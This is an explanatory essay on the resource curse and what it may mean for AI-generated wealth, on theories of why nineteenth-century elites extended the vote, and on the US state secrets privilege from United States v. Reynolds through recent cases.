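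In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Most of those two centuries provide little evidence about oil wealth, because no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Until the late 1960s, a few foreign companies also took most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. By one estimate, the governments' share of the profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

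From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democracies more than twice as often, or five times as often if oil producers are defined as countries that produced at least $500 of oil per person. Haber and Menaldo judged each country by its own history, which misses this difference because many oil states did become somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but other countries changed much more.

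The later effect survives fixed effects, which Ross's original result did not, but its size is uncertain. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person (one standard deviation) lowers democracy over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the change began in 1980, but by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. Oil explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in democracy scores among oil producers after 1984. Andersen and Ross say they can't prove nationalisation was the cause, because the data on it is too poor. Ross also made the original claim, so the reply isn't an independent check on it.

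The remaining evidence supports a narrower claim than a general oil curse. Andersen and Ross cite other research in which oil keeps dictatorships in place but has no average effect on existing democracies. In a review of the field, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) likewise concludes that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. If AI income works the same way, people living under dictators have more to fear from it than voters in established democracies.

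Oil seems to have protected dictators once the state, rather than foreign companies, received the profits. Private companies now earn most of the income from AI. A government that taxed that income heavily or took over the companies might gain the same independence from its citizens that oil states gained in the 1970s. Public ownership could therefore make rulers harder to remove unless somebody else controls how they use the money.

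### What resource money does to a town

Elected governments can also fail to turn resource money into benefits. Caselli and Michaels (2013), in *Do oil windfalls improve living standards?*, compared Brazilian municipalities that produced different amounts of oil. An earlier version of the paper found that offshore oil had no effect on the rest of the local economy, so any change in those places probably came from the royalties that Petrobras, the national oil company, paid to the local government.

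Brazil's oil-rich municipalities had more revenue and reported spending more on public services. But surveys and official records showed that services, infrastructure, welfare payments and household incomes improved less than the extra spending implied, if at all. Theft, inflated contracts and waste could all produce this gap. Brazilians elect their mayors, so voting was evidently not enough to get them what the money should have bought.

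One possible reason is that people watch officials less carefully when the money isn't theirs. Paler (2013), in *Keeping the Public Purse*, tested this with 1,863 people in Blora, a poor Indonesian district that expected large revenues from oil and gas. Her dissertation, *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior* (2012), explains that canvassers visited people at home in the months before a local election and paid them for their time. Some received 14,000 rupiah (about $1.40) and had to hand over 4,000 as a pretend tax, to which the canvasser added 6,000 from elsewhere to represent the district's budget. The others received 10,000 and paid no tax, so both groups kept the same amount. The untaxed group saw a budget of 10,000, of which 8,000 came from central government transfers, natural resources and similar windfalls.

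Participants then received a postcard on which they could say they were satisfied with the district government or wanted it to do better. The election candidates would see the results. Participants had to take the card to a mailbox about ten minutes' walk away, so replying took a little more commitment than answering a survey.

The pretend tax raised the share of people willing to monitor the budget by five percentage points, and the share who used the postcard to complain by six points. It didn't make people more likely to return a postcard or to take part in politics in other ways. Paler attributes the increases to people feeling more strongly that the budget belonged to them.

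Half of the participants also learned how the district had spent its money, including that only about 30 per cent had gone directly to programmes and services for citizens. Among those who learned this, people who had paid no tax cared just as much about the misuse as people who had. According to FORRT's catalogue of replications, other researchers used Paler's data and code to reproduce seven of eight claims from *Keeping the Public Purse*, four of them approximately.

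These are small effects from a 40-cent payment on a single day. The experiment also didn't compare taxpayers with people who had never paid tax, since 93 per cent of participants said their household had paid at least one tax in the past year. Still, the results suggest that taxes give people a reason to look at the accounts, and that people who see bad accounts object to them whether or not they paid. If AI income replaced taxes, publishing the accounts might make up for some of the lost vigilance, provided that voters could still punish officials for what they found.

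Resource money doesn't always replace taxes. After a 1999 reform, some Indonesian districts received a windfall from natural resources while neighbouring districts in other provinces did not. *Resource Windfalls and Local Government Behavior* compared the two groups and found that the windfall raised spending without lowering local taxes. But Indonesian districts have little power over taxation, so a national government with a large AI income might act differently.

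### Norway and Botswana

Some resource-rich countries have remained democratic. In Ross's index, based mostly on 1995 data, Norway ranked sixteenth for reliance on oil exports. Botswana, which mines diamonds, ranked first for reliance on other minerals, at 35 per cent of GDP. Ross's estimate for minerals implies that this reliance should have lowered Botswana's score by about 1.6 points on his ten-point democracy scale.

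The usual explanation for Norway's success with oil is that it had good institutions first. Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* quotes the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who pointed out that the country had been a stable democracy since 1905. By the time prospectors found oil, Norway had an honest bureaucracy, reliable courts and a press that examined both. It saves its oil income in a public fund with rules on how much the government may spend. Drago and Laine also cite research by Masi and Ricciuti finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those already fairly democratic did not.

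Botswana fits this explanation less well. It became independent in 1966, and prospectors found its first major diamond deposit the following year, so its elected parliament was barely older than the discovery. If earlier institutions protected the country, they must have been much older ones, such as the public assemblies where Tswana chiefs had to listen to criticism. Elections were also a limited check, because the same party governed until 2024.

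Two successes can't prove that early institutions were the cause. Norway was already fairly rich and had many other industries when it found oil, and Ross's model predicts little harm in such places. Venezuela is some evidence that the order matters, since it was a major oil producer well before it became a stable democracy in 1958, and it later lost that democracy. But it is only one more case, and many other things went wrong there.

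Drago and Laine worry about governments that no longer need their citizens, a situation neither Norway nor Botswana has faced. Norway's oil industry needed few workers, but nearly all Norwegians were still needed in the rest of the economy, and about 70 per cent of the state's revenue came from sources other than oil. Norwegians could still strike or withhold taxes if the government misused the oil money. Their institutions have managed a windfall well while the people upholding them were needed, and nobody knows how long those institutions would last if the people were not.

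### People whom democracies already support

Democracies already spend a great deal on people who will never repay it. They pay pensions to retirees and look after people too disabled to work. A government that cared only about its financial return would have stopped supporting them.

This doesn't contradict Drago and Laine's premises, since pensioners vote. But it suggests that votes, habit and compassion can do a lot without a financial motive. A later chapter of *The Intelligence Curse* accepts that cultures and institutions have great inertia, but argues that incentives still shape societies in the long run. It borrows an example from MacInnes and colleagues about ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could afford bronze weapons and chariots, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, and power and wealth became less concentrated.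 On this view, a state that spends heavily on people who add nothing to its strength will eventually lose to one that doesn't.

However, such changes took generations in the past and may be slow again. Drago and Laine give no reason to think that welfare states would collapse as quickly as AI could replace workers. If AI made the economy many times larger, supporting everyone might also take such a small share of it that rival states would gain little by refusing to do so. Drago and Laine respond that competition and greed have no natural stopping point, and that nobody should rely on an arrangement in which they have no power.

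Those who claim that AI wealth frees rulers from their citizens could make the stronger reply that people who don't work today have allies who do. Workers pay for pensions and vote for them, partly because they expect to draw one, and they can strike if a government takes pensions away. If hardly anyone worked, pensioners would lose those allies. Governments can already withdraw support when its recipients have little leverage. In 2021 the United States expanded its tax credit for families with children, which lifted about 3.7 million children out of poverty. Congress then let the expansion lapse, and child poverty rose sharply the next year.

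Many of the worst rentier states never gave their people much to lose, but a rich democracy would have to take schools, pensions and hospitals away from voters who already had them. That is much harder while elections still matter. Drago and Laine conclude that democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse. Kulveit and colleagues are less confident that democracy would survive once states no longer needed their citizens' work.

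## Why nineteenth-century elites extended the vote

Whether democracy could survive once states no longer need their citizens depends partly on why powerful people accepted it. At the start of the nineteenth century, few Europeans could vote, and most voters had property to lose if everyone else gained a say over taxes. Yet Britain widened its electorate in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and by about 1920 most western countries had given all men the vote. If elites extended the vote mainly because they feared revolt, technology that made revolt hopeless would remove their main reason for sharing power.

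### The commitment problem

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that elites conceded the vote to prevent revolution. Elites would have preferred to promise money and keep control, but they faced a commitment problem, because everybody could see that they would later have a reason to break the promise. The threat of revolution grows during a slump or after a lost war, then fades. Once it has faded, an elite that still sets the taxes has no reason to keep paying. Giving poor people the vote lets them set the taxes themselves, even when there is no threat of revolution.

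An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the poor get 10 in each period if the elite share nothing, and 20 if they share. The poor discount the future by a factor of 0.9, so a payment one period away is worth nine tenths as much as the same payment now. If they have the vote, they choose sharing every time, which is worth

20 + 20 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.9² + … = 20 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 200

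If the elite never share, the poor get 100 by the same calculation. A revolt would get them 150 in total, less than they would get from the vote, because fighting destroys part of the country's wealth.

The poor can revolt only in some periods, and q is the chance of such a threat in each later period. An elite that keeps power will share during a threat and stop when it passes. The poor therefore get 20 now, and in each later period they can expect 10 plus a chance q of another 10. This is worth

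20 + (10 + 10q) × (0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 110 + 90q

If q is 0.5, sharing only under threat is worth 155 to the poor, so they accept it and the elite keep power. If q is 0.1, it is worth only 119, so the poor would rather revolt and the elite have to concede the vote. The poor are indifferent between accepting and revolting when q is about 0.44.

This means that people who can often threaten revolt are less likely to get the vote, because they can rely on their own strength to keep receiving money. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany's rulers, who faced the largest socialist party in Europe, created a welfare state in the nineteenth century but kept real power until defeat in 1918. Sharing wealth also seems to have delayed democracy in South Korea and Taiwan, whose governments feared communist revolt and redistributed about half and a quarter of their farmland, respectively.

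The claim that the elite must concede the vote at q = 0.1 needs qualifying, because neither always conceding nor always delaying is a stable policy. If the poor expect to receive the vote at the next threat, accepting one round of sharing and waiting is worth about 157 to them, more than revolt, so the elite can safely delay. But if the elite delay every time, waiting is worth only 119 and the poor should revolt. When threats are rarer, at q = 0.05, waiting is worth about 141 even to people who expect the vote next time. That is less than revolt, so the elite have to concede at once. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018), in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction*, later amended their result on when elites concede, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on that correction.

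The vote is also worth 200 only if nobody can take it back. If the elite could cancel it as soon as the crowds went home, it would be worth no more than the promise it replaced. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the elite can't do this, because people are harder to exclude once they have voting rights and parties of their own. That assumption did not hold in France. The revolution of 1848 gave all Frenchmen the vote, but new restrictions took it away from 2.8 million of them in 1850, and Louis Napoleon seized power in a coup the following year.

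### What machine-run forces would change

Machine-run soldiers and police that could not refuse orders would change two of the numbers in this example. The first is the value of revolt. If a successful revolt would give the poor 150 and a failed one would leave them with nothing, cutting their chance of success to one half makes revolt worth only 75. That is less than the 100 they get by doing nothing, so the elite need not concede either the vote or the money.

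The second is the cost of repression, which *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014) adds to the theory. Elites facing a serious threat choose repression over reform if it costs them less than everything they would lose under democracy. For example, if democracy would cost them 10 a period, or 100 over time, they would pay up to 100 for repression. Repression by human soldiers is expensive, partly because the soldiers may change sides. Cheap machines loyal to one leader, one of the main risk factors for an AI-enabled coup, would make repression attractive to elites who would once have compromised.

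The same reasoning applies to an automation dividend. If the people who controlled the machines feared nobody, they could break a promise to share the proceeds, just as elites could break a promise to a crowd once it had gone home. The vote makes such a promise more credible but doesn't guarantee it. Alaska's elected leaders, for example, have cut the state's oil dividend.

All of this assumes that fear was the main reason for reform. Elites who shared power out of principle, or because they gained from it, might keep sharing it even after revolt became hopeless.

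### Riots and reform in Britain and Europe

The best evidence that fear mattered comes from the English countryside, where farm labourers began attacking property in August 1830 in the Swing riots. Britain had held a general election that summer, and it held another in the spring of 1831 that was in effect a referendum on a bill to widen the vote. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, mapped 2,818 riots and counted how many were within ten kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. They compared these counts with the change in seats won by the Whigs and Radicals, who supported the bill.

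Constituencies with more riots nearby swung towards reform. In the simplest comparison, the riots account for about half of the reformers' gains between the two elections. Riots might have been more common in places that were turning towards reform anyway, so Aidt and Franck also estimated their effect using each constituency's travel time from Sevenoaks in Kent, where the unrest began before spreading along the roads. This estimate was large enough to explain all of the gains. The method assumes that travel time from Sevenoaks affected the vote only through the riots. Reassuringly, the places where people later rioted had not been unusually favourable to reform in 1830.

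Fear seems to have had less effect on members of parliament. The bill had survived its crucial Commons vote in March 1831 by 302 to 301. Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, compared how members voted with what had happened in the areas they represented. Violence in towns had some influence, but less than petitions and peaceful meetings, and rural violence had none. Members also tended to support the bill if they stood to gain from it. These results are compatible with the election study, because most members did not live in their constituencies, while the voters had seen the riots for themselves. But the results suggest that organised persuasion can win reform without a credible threat to overthrow the government.

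A better-known piece of evidence is much weaker. Acemoglu and Robinson quote the prime minister, Earl Grey, as wanting to prevent "the necessity of revolution". In *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, Osborne (2017) traced the remark to a speech of November 1830, before the government had introduced any bill. He also found that Acemoglu and Robinson had joined it to a sentence from another source. He thinks that by "revolution" Grey meant sweeping changes such as universal suffrage, which a modest reform would make unnecessary. In the same speech Grey spoke of people who expected "revolution and not reform", which supports this reading.

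A larger difficulty with using 1832 to support the theory is that the labourers who rioted couldn't vote before or after the Reform Act. The Act raised the electorate from 2 or 3 per cent of the English population to between 4 and 6 per cent, mostly by adding fairly prosperous men. In Acemoglu and Robinson's basic model, such a partial reform is useless because it gives the poor no control over future taxes. They suggest adding a middle class to the model so that the vote can spread in stages. An elite that wins over the middle class may leave the poor without leaders, but that differs from committing itself to share with the poor.

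Evidence from the rest of Europe supports the idea that elites extended the vote in response to danger. Aidt and Jensen used revolutions abroad to measure how threatened each government felt between 1820 and 1938, since a neighbour's revolution could both encourage rebels and alarm rulers. One additional revolutionary event was associated with a two-percentage-point increase in the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries. It also raised the odds of a suffrage reform by 75 per cent, so a country with a 4 per cent chance of reform in a given year would have a chance of about 7 per cent.

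Countries that were ready for democracy might also have been more exposed to news of revolution. Aidt and Jensen controlled for income, education, war and other possible causes, and calculated that unmeasured differences would have to matter at least two and a half times as much as the measured ones to explain away their main result. Aidt is an author of all three studies, so evidence from other researchers is useful. Dasgupta and Ziblatt, whose work Aidt and Franck summarise, found a similar pattern in financial markets. Investors demanded a higher return on British government bonds before the 1832 reform, and the return fell back immediately after it passed.

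### Elites who wanted better government

Elites may also have widened the vote because they expected to benefit. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, start from the premise that when few people could vote, politicians won elections by buying wavering voters' support with jobs, contracts and other favours, and neglected services that would have helped everybody.

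Suppose a town has 100 to spend on either favours or a sewer that would be worth 1.5 to every voter. With 100 voters, a politician can give 51 of them almost 2 each, which they will prefer to the sewer. With 200 voters, he needs 101 supporters and can give each of them slightly less than 1, so the sewer wins. In the smaller electorate, a voter who didn't know whether he would be among the 51 could expect favours worth only 1 on average. He would do better if more people could vote, even if he cared nothing for the new voters and did not fear a revolt.

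English cities badly needed sewers. Life expectancy in the large provincial cities was only 29 years in the 1830s, and cholera killed 32,000 people in England in 1831 and 1832. Disease that began in poor districts spread to rich ones. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17 per cent in 1790 to 41 per cent in 1890, and much of the increase went on drains, clean water and paved roads. Spending on poor relief fell from 2 per cent of GDP in 1820 to less than 1 per cent for most of the rest of the century, whereas one would expect it to have risen if elites had widened the vote to promise the poor more money.

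Voting rules also changed in opposite directions. While parliament widened its own electorate, it gave wealthier property owners up to six votes each in elections for the bodies that ran poor relief. This is hard to explain if elites had come to believe that everyone deserved an equal say, or if they were trying to guarantee the poor a larger income.

Acemoglu and Robinson have better evidence from later in the century. After the reforms of 1867 and 1884 brought in working-class voters, British taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 per cent in 1870 to 100 per cent in 1900. Lizzeri and Persico accept that fear of revolt and the desire for better services could both have contributed to extending the vote. The importance of each may have varied from one reform to the next.

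The timing of the benefits is a problem for both theories. *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* points out that redistribution and public health spending came decades after 1832, so they are doubtful motives for people voting in 1832. Professional police forces, however, appeared in every major British town within a few years and were the largest new civil expense the towns had ever taken on. The middle-class voters who gained the vote in 1832 were soon paying taxes for these forces, which were a better means of controlling the rest of the population.

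Party rivalry is a less convincing explanation. In 1867 the Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli passed a wider reform than the Liberal bill he had helped defeat a year earlier, perhaps hoping that the new voters would be grateful. His party lost the next election. The reform was a poor way to win votes because it increased the electorate by 145 per cent in the towns but by only 45 per cent in the counties, where the Conservatives were strongest.

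Principle probably mattered more when women gained the vote. British suffragettes bombed railway stations and cut telegraph lines, but Acemoglu and Robinson don't think this posed a serious threat of revolution. They attribute women's suffrage mostly to changing social values, and think it was easier to concede because it didn't threaten to move much wealth from rich to poor. This is encouraging for people without the power to revolt, but less so if they want a large share of the income from AI.

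### Mass armies

Governments may also have widened the vote because they needed soldiers. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) studied why the armies of thirteen great powers grew so large and then shrank between 1600 and 2000. Before railways, armies had to carry their supplies or take food from the land they crossed, so an army of millions would soon have starved. Railways could feed such an army, so states could put as much as a tenth of their population in uniform.

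Armies grew sharply after 1859, when France made the first major military use of railways, and countries with more track mobilised more of their people. With a few exceptions, governments did not lay more track when they expected war, which suggests they did not build railways mainly to raise large armies. The French Revolution, which historians often credit with inventing the mass army, had no clear effect on the size of armies across the great powers.

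Armies shrank again after about 1970, as precision weapons let states destroy distant targets. By the end of the 1970s, Soviet planners feared that such weapons would defeat their plan to send a mass army across Europe. The evidence that precision weapons caused the decline is weaker than the evidence about railways, because Onorato and colleagues could not rule out other reasons why countries acquired missiles and cut their armies at the same time.

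Their study explains the size of armies better than the extension of the vote. Several countries adopted universal suffrage around the First World War, and Aidt and Jensen found some evidence that war led to reform. But Britain passed its first Reform Act 27 years before the railway campaign of 1859, so the need for a mass army cannot explain that reform. Western democracies also kept universal suffrage after their armies shrank. This suggests that voting rights can outlast one of the reasons for granting them, although these states still needed their citizens as workers and taxpayers.

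### Whether broad power improves results

Voting rights are a useful safeguard only if they change what governments do. Acemoglu, Naidu, Restrepo and Robinson tested one possible effect, economic growth, in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), using data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Countries often become democratic during an economic slump, so later growth might be a recovery rather than a benefit of democracy. The economists therefore compared countries whose incomes had followed similar paths beforehand. They estimated that becoming a democracy raised GDP per person by about 20 per cent in the long run, with more investment in machinery, schooling and health.

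This is good evidence that sharing power broadly need not make a country poorer. It is less useful for forecasting an economy run by AI, where schooling would add much less to output.

Growth doesn't show who gets the money either. An earlier paper by the same four economists, *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (2013), found that democracy increased tax revenue as a share of GDP but had no reliable effect on inequality. One possible reason is that rich people can capture a democracy through lobbying and campaign money. Another is that middle-income voters may direct the benefits to themselves.

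In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined whether some groups had more influence than others over US government policy. They took 1,779 policy questions from polls conducted between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government adopted each proposed change within four years. They then estimated the separate influence of people with average incomes, people richer than 90 per cent of the population, and organised interest groups. The government adopted about 18 per cent of the changes that few affluent people supported, compared with 45 per cent of those that most affluent people supported. Once Gilens and Page had allowed for what affluent people and interest groups wanted, the views of average citizens made almost no difference.

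Critics replied that middle-income and rich Americans usually want the same things, which makes it hard to separate their influence. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90 per cent of the questions. When they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle 47 per cent, which makes it hard to believe that average citizens have no influence. However, counting wins this way gives a narrow disagreement the same weight as a deep one, so it may understate how much the rich prevail on the questions they care about most.

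Rich people and ordinary voters might not continue to agree so often if the rich lost their reason to invest in everyone else, as the intelligence curse predicts. Ordinary voters would then have to win more disputes with the rich, and fewer than 200 of the questions that Gilens and Page studied involved such a dispute.

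## United States v. Reynolds and the state secrets privilege

People without the votes to change their government's policy can sometimes sue, and a judge can order officials to hand over records that no voter could get. In the United States, however, the government can resist such an order on national security grounds by invoking the state secrets privilege. The modern form of the privilege comes from United States v. Reynolds, a case about a plane crash.

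### The crash and the widows' suit

On 6 October 1948 a B-29 bomber took off to test secret electronic equipment, with nine crew members and four civilian observers aboard. An engine caught fire, and the plane crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing six of the crew and three of the civilians. The civilians' widows sued under a law that makes the government liable for negligence much as a private person would be. They asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the three surviving crew members.

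The Secretary of the Air Force first replied that releasing the report would not be in the public interest, then formally claimed that the plane had been on "a highly secret mission". The Air Force's chief lawyer swore that disclosure would seriously hamper national security, and offered instead to let the widows' lawyers question the survivors about anything that wasn't classified. The trial judge ordered the government to show him the documents so that he could check the claim. When it declined, he treated the Air Force's negligence as proved and awarded damages, and an appeals court upheld the decision.

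In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court reversed the widows' award without reading the accident report. Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote that judges could not abandon control of the evidence to "the caprice of executive officers", but that they should not always insist on seeing it, even privately in chambers. He found a reasonable danger that the report mentioned the plane's secret equipment, at a time when the country was preparing for war. He also thought the widows had little need of the report, because nothing suggested that the equipment had caused the crash and the survivors could testify about what had. But survivors who could describe the fire might not have known what the mechanics had failed to do before the flight.

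The widows settled for 75 per cent of the original award. In early 2000, Judith Palya Loether, whose father had died in the crash, learned online that the government had declassified its Air Force accident records. She ordered the accident report, which described poor maintenance. According to *Original state secrets case papers not fraud court* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2005), the papers showed negligence by the base commander, the mechanics and the crew.

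### Why the courts would not reopen the case

One of the widows and the families of the other two sued in 2003 for the quarter of the award they had not received, arguing that Air Force officials had lied to the courts about what the report contained. The Third Circuit rejected the claim in *Herring v. United States* (2005). To overturn such an old judgment, the families had to show that an officer of the court had intentionally deceived the court itself. Their case rested on an accusation of perjury, so it would fail if the officials' sworn statements could reasonably be read as truthful.

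Much of the argument was about the word "its" in the secretary's claim. He had written that the plane carried confidential equipment and that "any disclosure of its mission or information concerning its operation or performance" would be harmful. The families took "its" to mean the equipment, which would have made the claim false. The government took it to mean the B-29, whose workings the report did discuss. The judges found the government's reading more natural and noted that the widows' own lawyers had read the sentence that way in their Supreme Court brief.

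The government also argued that details which look trivial today might have been sensitive fifty years ago. The judges didn't need to decide this, but they noted that the report named the 3150th Electronics Squadron and revealed that the project needed an aircraft that could drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet or higher. They wrote that a court could hardly know which of these facts a Soviet spy would have wanted.

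*Herring* therefore established that the officials had not provably lied, not that the report contained real secrets. Justice Neil Gorsuch went too far when he wrote, in his dissent from the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), that it had contained none, because it included details about the squadron and the mission. But a censor could have blacked out those details and left the findings about maintenance, which the widows needed. Protecting the workings of the B-29 was a poor reason to withhold the rest, because the Soviet Union had built its own copy of the bomber before the crash, using American planes that had landed there during the war.

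### How the test works

Courts still apply the test from *Reynolds*, which the Supreme Court restated in 2022:

1. The head of the department that controls the information must consider it personally and make a formal claim. A private company or an individual official can't invoke the privilege.
2. The judge decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose something that should stay secret for the sake of national security. The government has to show this, but judges are reluctant to second-guess it on military and foreign affairs.
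3. If the government has offered a valid reason, the judge considers how badly the other side needs the evidence. The greater the need, the harder the judge should press, which can include reading the documents in private.
4. Once the judge is satisfied that the secret is real, the evidence stays out, however badly the other side needs it.

The judge never weighs the need for secrecy against the injustice of withholding the evidence. The privilege applies whether or not the government obtained the evidence lawfully. Just Security notes that the Justice Department's policy is not to defend a privilege claim made to conceal a violation of the law or prevent embarrassment. However, this leaves the department to check the claims of the government it represents.

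When a court upholds the privilege, the case usually continues without the secret evidence. The person suing can still win with other witnesses and documents, but may have none. Courts dismiss some suits at once because their whole subject is secret, a rule that Elsea and Liu, writing for the Congressional Research Service, trace to *Totten v. United States*, an 1876 case about an alleged contract to spy for the government. Courts have also dismissed suits because the government could not defend itself without revealing a secret, or because the trial would create too great a risk of revealing one.

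A dismissal can protect the government from a claim that has merit. Richard Horn, a former drug enforcement agent, alleged that American officials had illegally tapped his phone in Burma in 1993. The Federation of American Scientists' *Sealed v. Sealed* reports that Judge Royce Lamberth dismissed the suit in 2004, calling the privilege "absolute". An appeals court later revived the suit, and in 2009 Lamberth found that CIA officials had misled him about whether a defendant was still under cover. The government paid Horn $3 million to settle.

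The privilege can also decide a dispute between private parties. It blocked a suit by the Greek businessman Victor Restis against an American advocacy group for falsely accusing him of trading illegally with Iran. The Federation of American Scientists' *Private Lawsuit Jeopardizes State Secrets, US Says* describes how an agency that the government would not name, even to Restis, asked the court to dismiss the whole case for reasons it would not disclose.

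### Two rulings in 2022

The Supreme Court decided two privilege cases on consecutive days in March 2022, and both strengthened the government's position. The first concerned Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner whom the CIA had believed to be a senior member of al-Qaeda. He was trying to help Polish prosecutors investigate his treatment at a secret CIA prison in 2002 and 2003. The United States had refused the prosecutors' requests for information, so his lawyers asked an American court to order evidence from the two contractors who had designed the CIA's interrogation programme.

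A former Polish president had said that the CIA prison existed with his knowledge, and the European Court of Human Rights had found beyond reasonable doubt that Zubaydah was held in Poland. But the CIA had never confirmed the location. The Supreme Court ruled that it could still be a state secret, because confirmation from an insider would remove any remaining doubt and show foreign intelligence services that the United States might not keep their cooperation secret. The Court relied on a sworn statement by the CIA's director, and six of the nine justices voted to dismiss the case.

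This is a good reason to refuse to name the country, but a weaker reason to end the case. Zubaydah's lawyers mostly wanted to know what had happened in his cell, and the government admitted that his interrogation and the conditions of his detention were no longer classified. The contractors had already testified in other proceedings, using code names for the prisons. Gorsuch, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have let them testify that way again, and Justice Elena Kagan largely agreed. The justices who favoured dismissal replied that twelve of the thirteen document requests mentioned Poland, so almost any answer would confirm the location. They left open whether a differently worded request could succeed.

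The second case is the Supreme Court's *Federal Bureau of Investigation v. Fazaga* (2022). Three Muslim men in California alleged that the FBI had spied on their communities because of their religion. A 1978 surveillance law lets judges examine secret material in private to decide whether surveillance was legal. An appeals court had ruled that this procedure replaced the privilege, so a judge could have used it to decide whether the FBI had broken the law. The justices unanimously disagreed because Congress had not clearly said that the procedure replaced the privilege. Samuel Alito, who had been one of the three judges in *Herring*, wrote the opinion. The Court did not decide whether the FBI's evidence was privileged or whether the suit had to end.

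The appeals court then revived some of the claims, reasoning that the government had not shown that it would lose a valid defence without the secret evidence. In April 2026 the Supreme Court cancelled that ruling too, according to Bloomberg Government's *US High Court Tosses Ninth Circuit Ruling in State-Secrets Case* (2026). It sent the case back because the FBI's former informant had withdrawn his claim that the bureau targeted people for their religion. He now says he organised the lawsuit as revenge. According to The Hill's *Supreme Court returns state-secrets privilege case to lower court* (2026), the three men replied that he had not given his new account under oath. More than a decade after the suit began, no court has settled whether the surveillance was lawful, and it is still unclear when a successful privilege claim must end a case.

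### Deportation flights and a judge who refused to accept the claim

In March 2025 the Trump administration used the privilege to withhold details of deportation flights from Judge James Boasberg, who was investigating whether it had disobeyed his order to stop deporting Venezuelans under a wartime law. Deeks told NPR (2025) that the claim was notable because the request had come from the judge rather than from the opposing lawyers. Officials argued that the flight details could complicate diplomacy and expose law enforcement methods. The deportees' lawyers answered in *Plaintiffs' Response to Defendants' Invocation of the State Secrets Privilege* (ACLU of D.C., 2025) that Boasberg already had enough information to conclude that officials had violated his order.

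The administration made a similar claim in the case of Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom it had deported to El Salvador by mistake. Judge Paula Xinis had ordered officials to bring him back and wanted to know what they had done to comply. Rubio (2025), the Secretary of State, declared that disclosure could cause "significant harm" to foreign relations and national security, and that he had discussed the details with knowledgeable staff. This satisfied the first step of the test, but Xinis thought it gave her no way to carry out the second. She called it "basically 'take my word for it'", according to The Journal's *Judge* (2025), and ordered a fuller explanation. The government brought Abrego Garcia back in June to face criminal charges.

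Judge Xinis showed that a judge can demand reasons without seeing or publishing any secret. However, she knew exactly which order the government might have broken, while the widows in *Reynolds* could only guess what the accident report contained.

### Why some secrets deserve protection

There are good reasons for a privilege of this kind. A radar or guidance system may work only while an enemy doesn't know how to jam it, and no court can make that information secret again once it is public. Damages can compensate a family later but can't restore a compromised weapon before the next battle. A country with an independent press and open courts also has to defend itself against rivals that have neither.

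Sources are even more vulnerable. Revealing an informant's name could get that person killed and discourage others from helping. Foreign intelligence services also weigh the risk of exposure, which is why the CIA refuses to confirm even what newspapers have already printed. These losses are hard for a judge to see because they include warnings that potential informants and foreign services never send.

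The hardest argument to answer is that facts that look harmless separately can reveal a secret when combined. A spy who already knew what the 3150th Electronics Squadron worked on could combine that with the Waycross report's details about the altitude and the need for a bomber, and work out what kind of weapon the Air Force was testing. A judge who sees only the document in the case can't reliably tell whether it is harmless, because a spy may have many others to combine it with.

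But this argument could justify hiding almost any fact, and a judge who lacks the other pieces of information can never show that it is wrong. It is most persuasive when officials can explain, at least to the judge in private, what kind of information the fact would help reveal.

### How much the government over-classifies

Whether judges should trust such explanations depends partly on how careful officials are with secrecy in general. In 1997 a commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan concluded that the government classified too much information and kept it secret for too long. The commission recommended that Congress set the rules for classification by law, but Congress has never passed a general law doing so.

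In his *Zubaydah* dissent, Gorsuch cites further evidence of over-classification. Former officials have estimated that 50 to 90 per cent of classified material shouldn't be secret, and the government seems to have classified a memo criticising it for classifying too many documents. Critics of over-classification include Donald Rumsfeld, a former Secretary of Defense, and Erwin Griswold, who argued the government's case against publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

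The official count of classification decisions rose from about 5.8 million in 1996 to about 49 million in 2017, but it doesn't measure how many of those decisions were wrong. Nearly all of them repeat an existing secret in a new document, and the spread of email probably explains part of the increase. The former officials' estimates address unnecessary classification more directly, but they are impressions rather than results from a random sample, and the range of 50 to 90 per cent suggests that nobody has measured it. Still, these officials had every reason to value secrecy, and they thought at least half of it was unnecessary.

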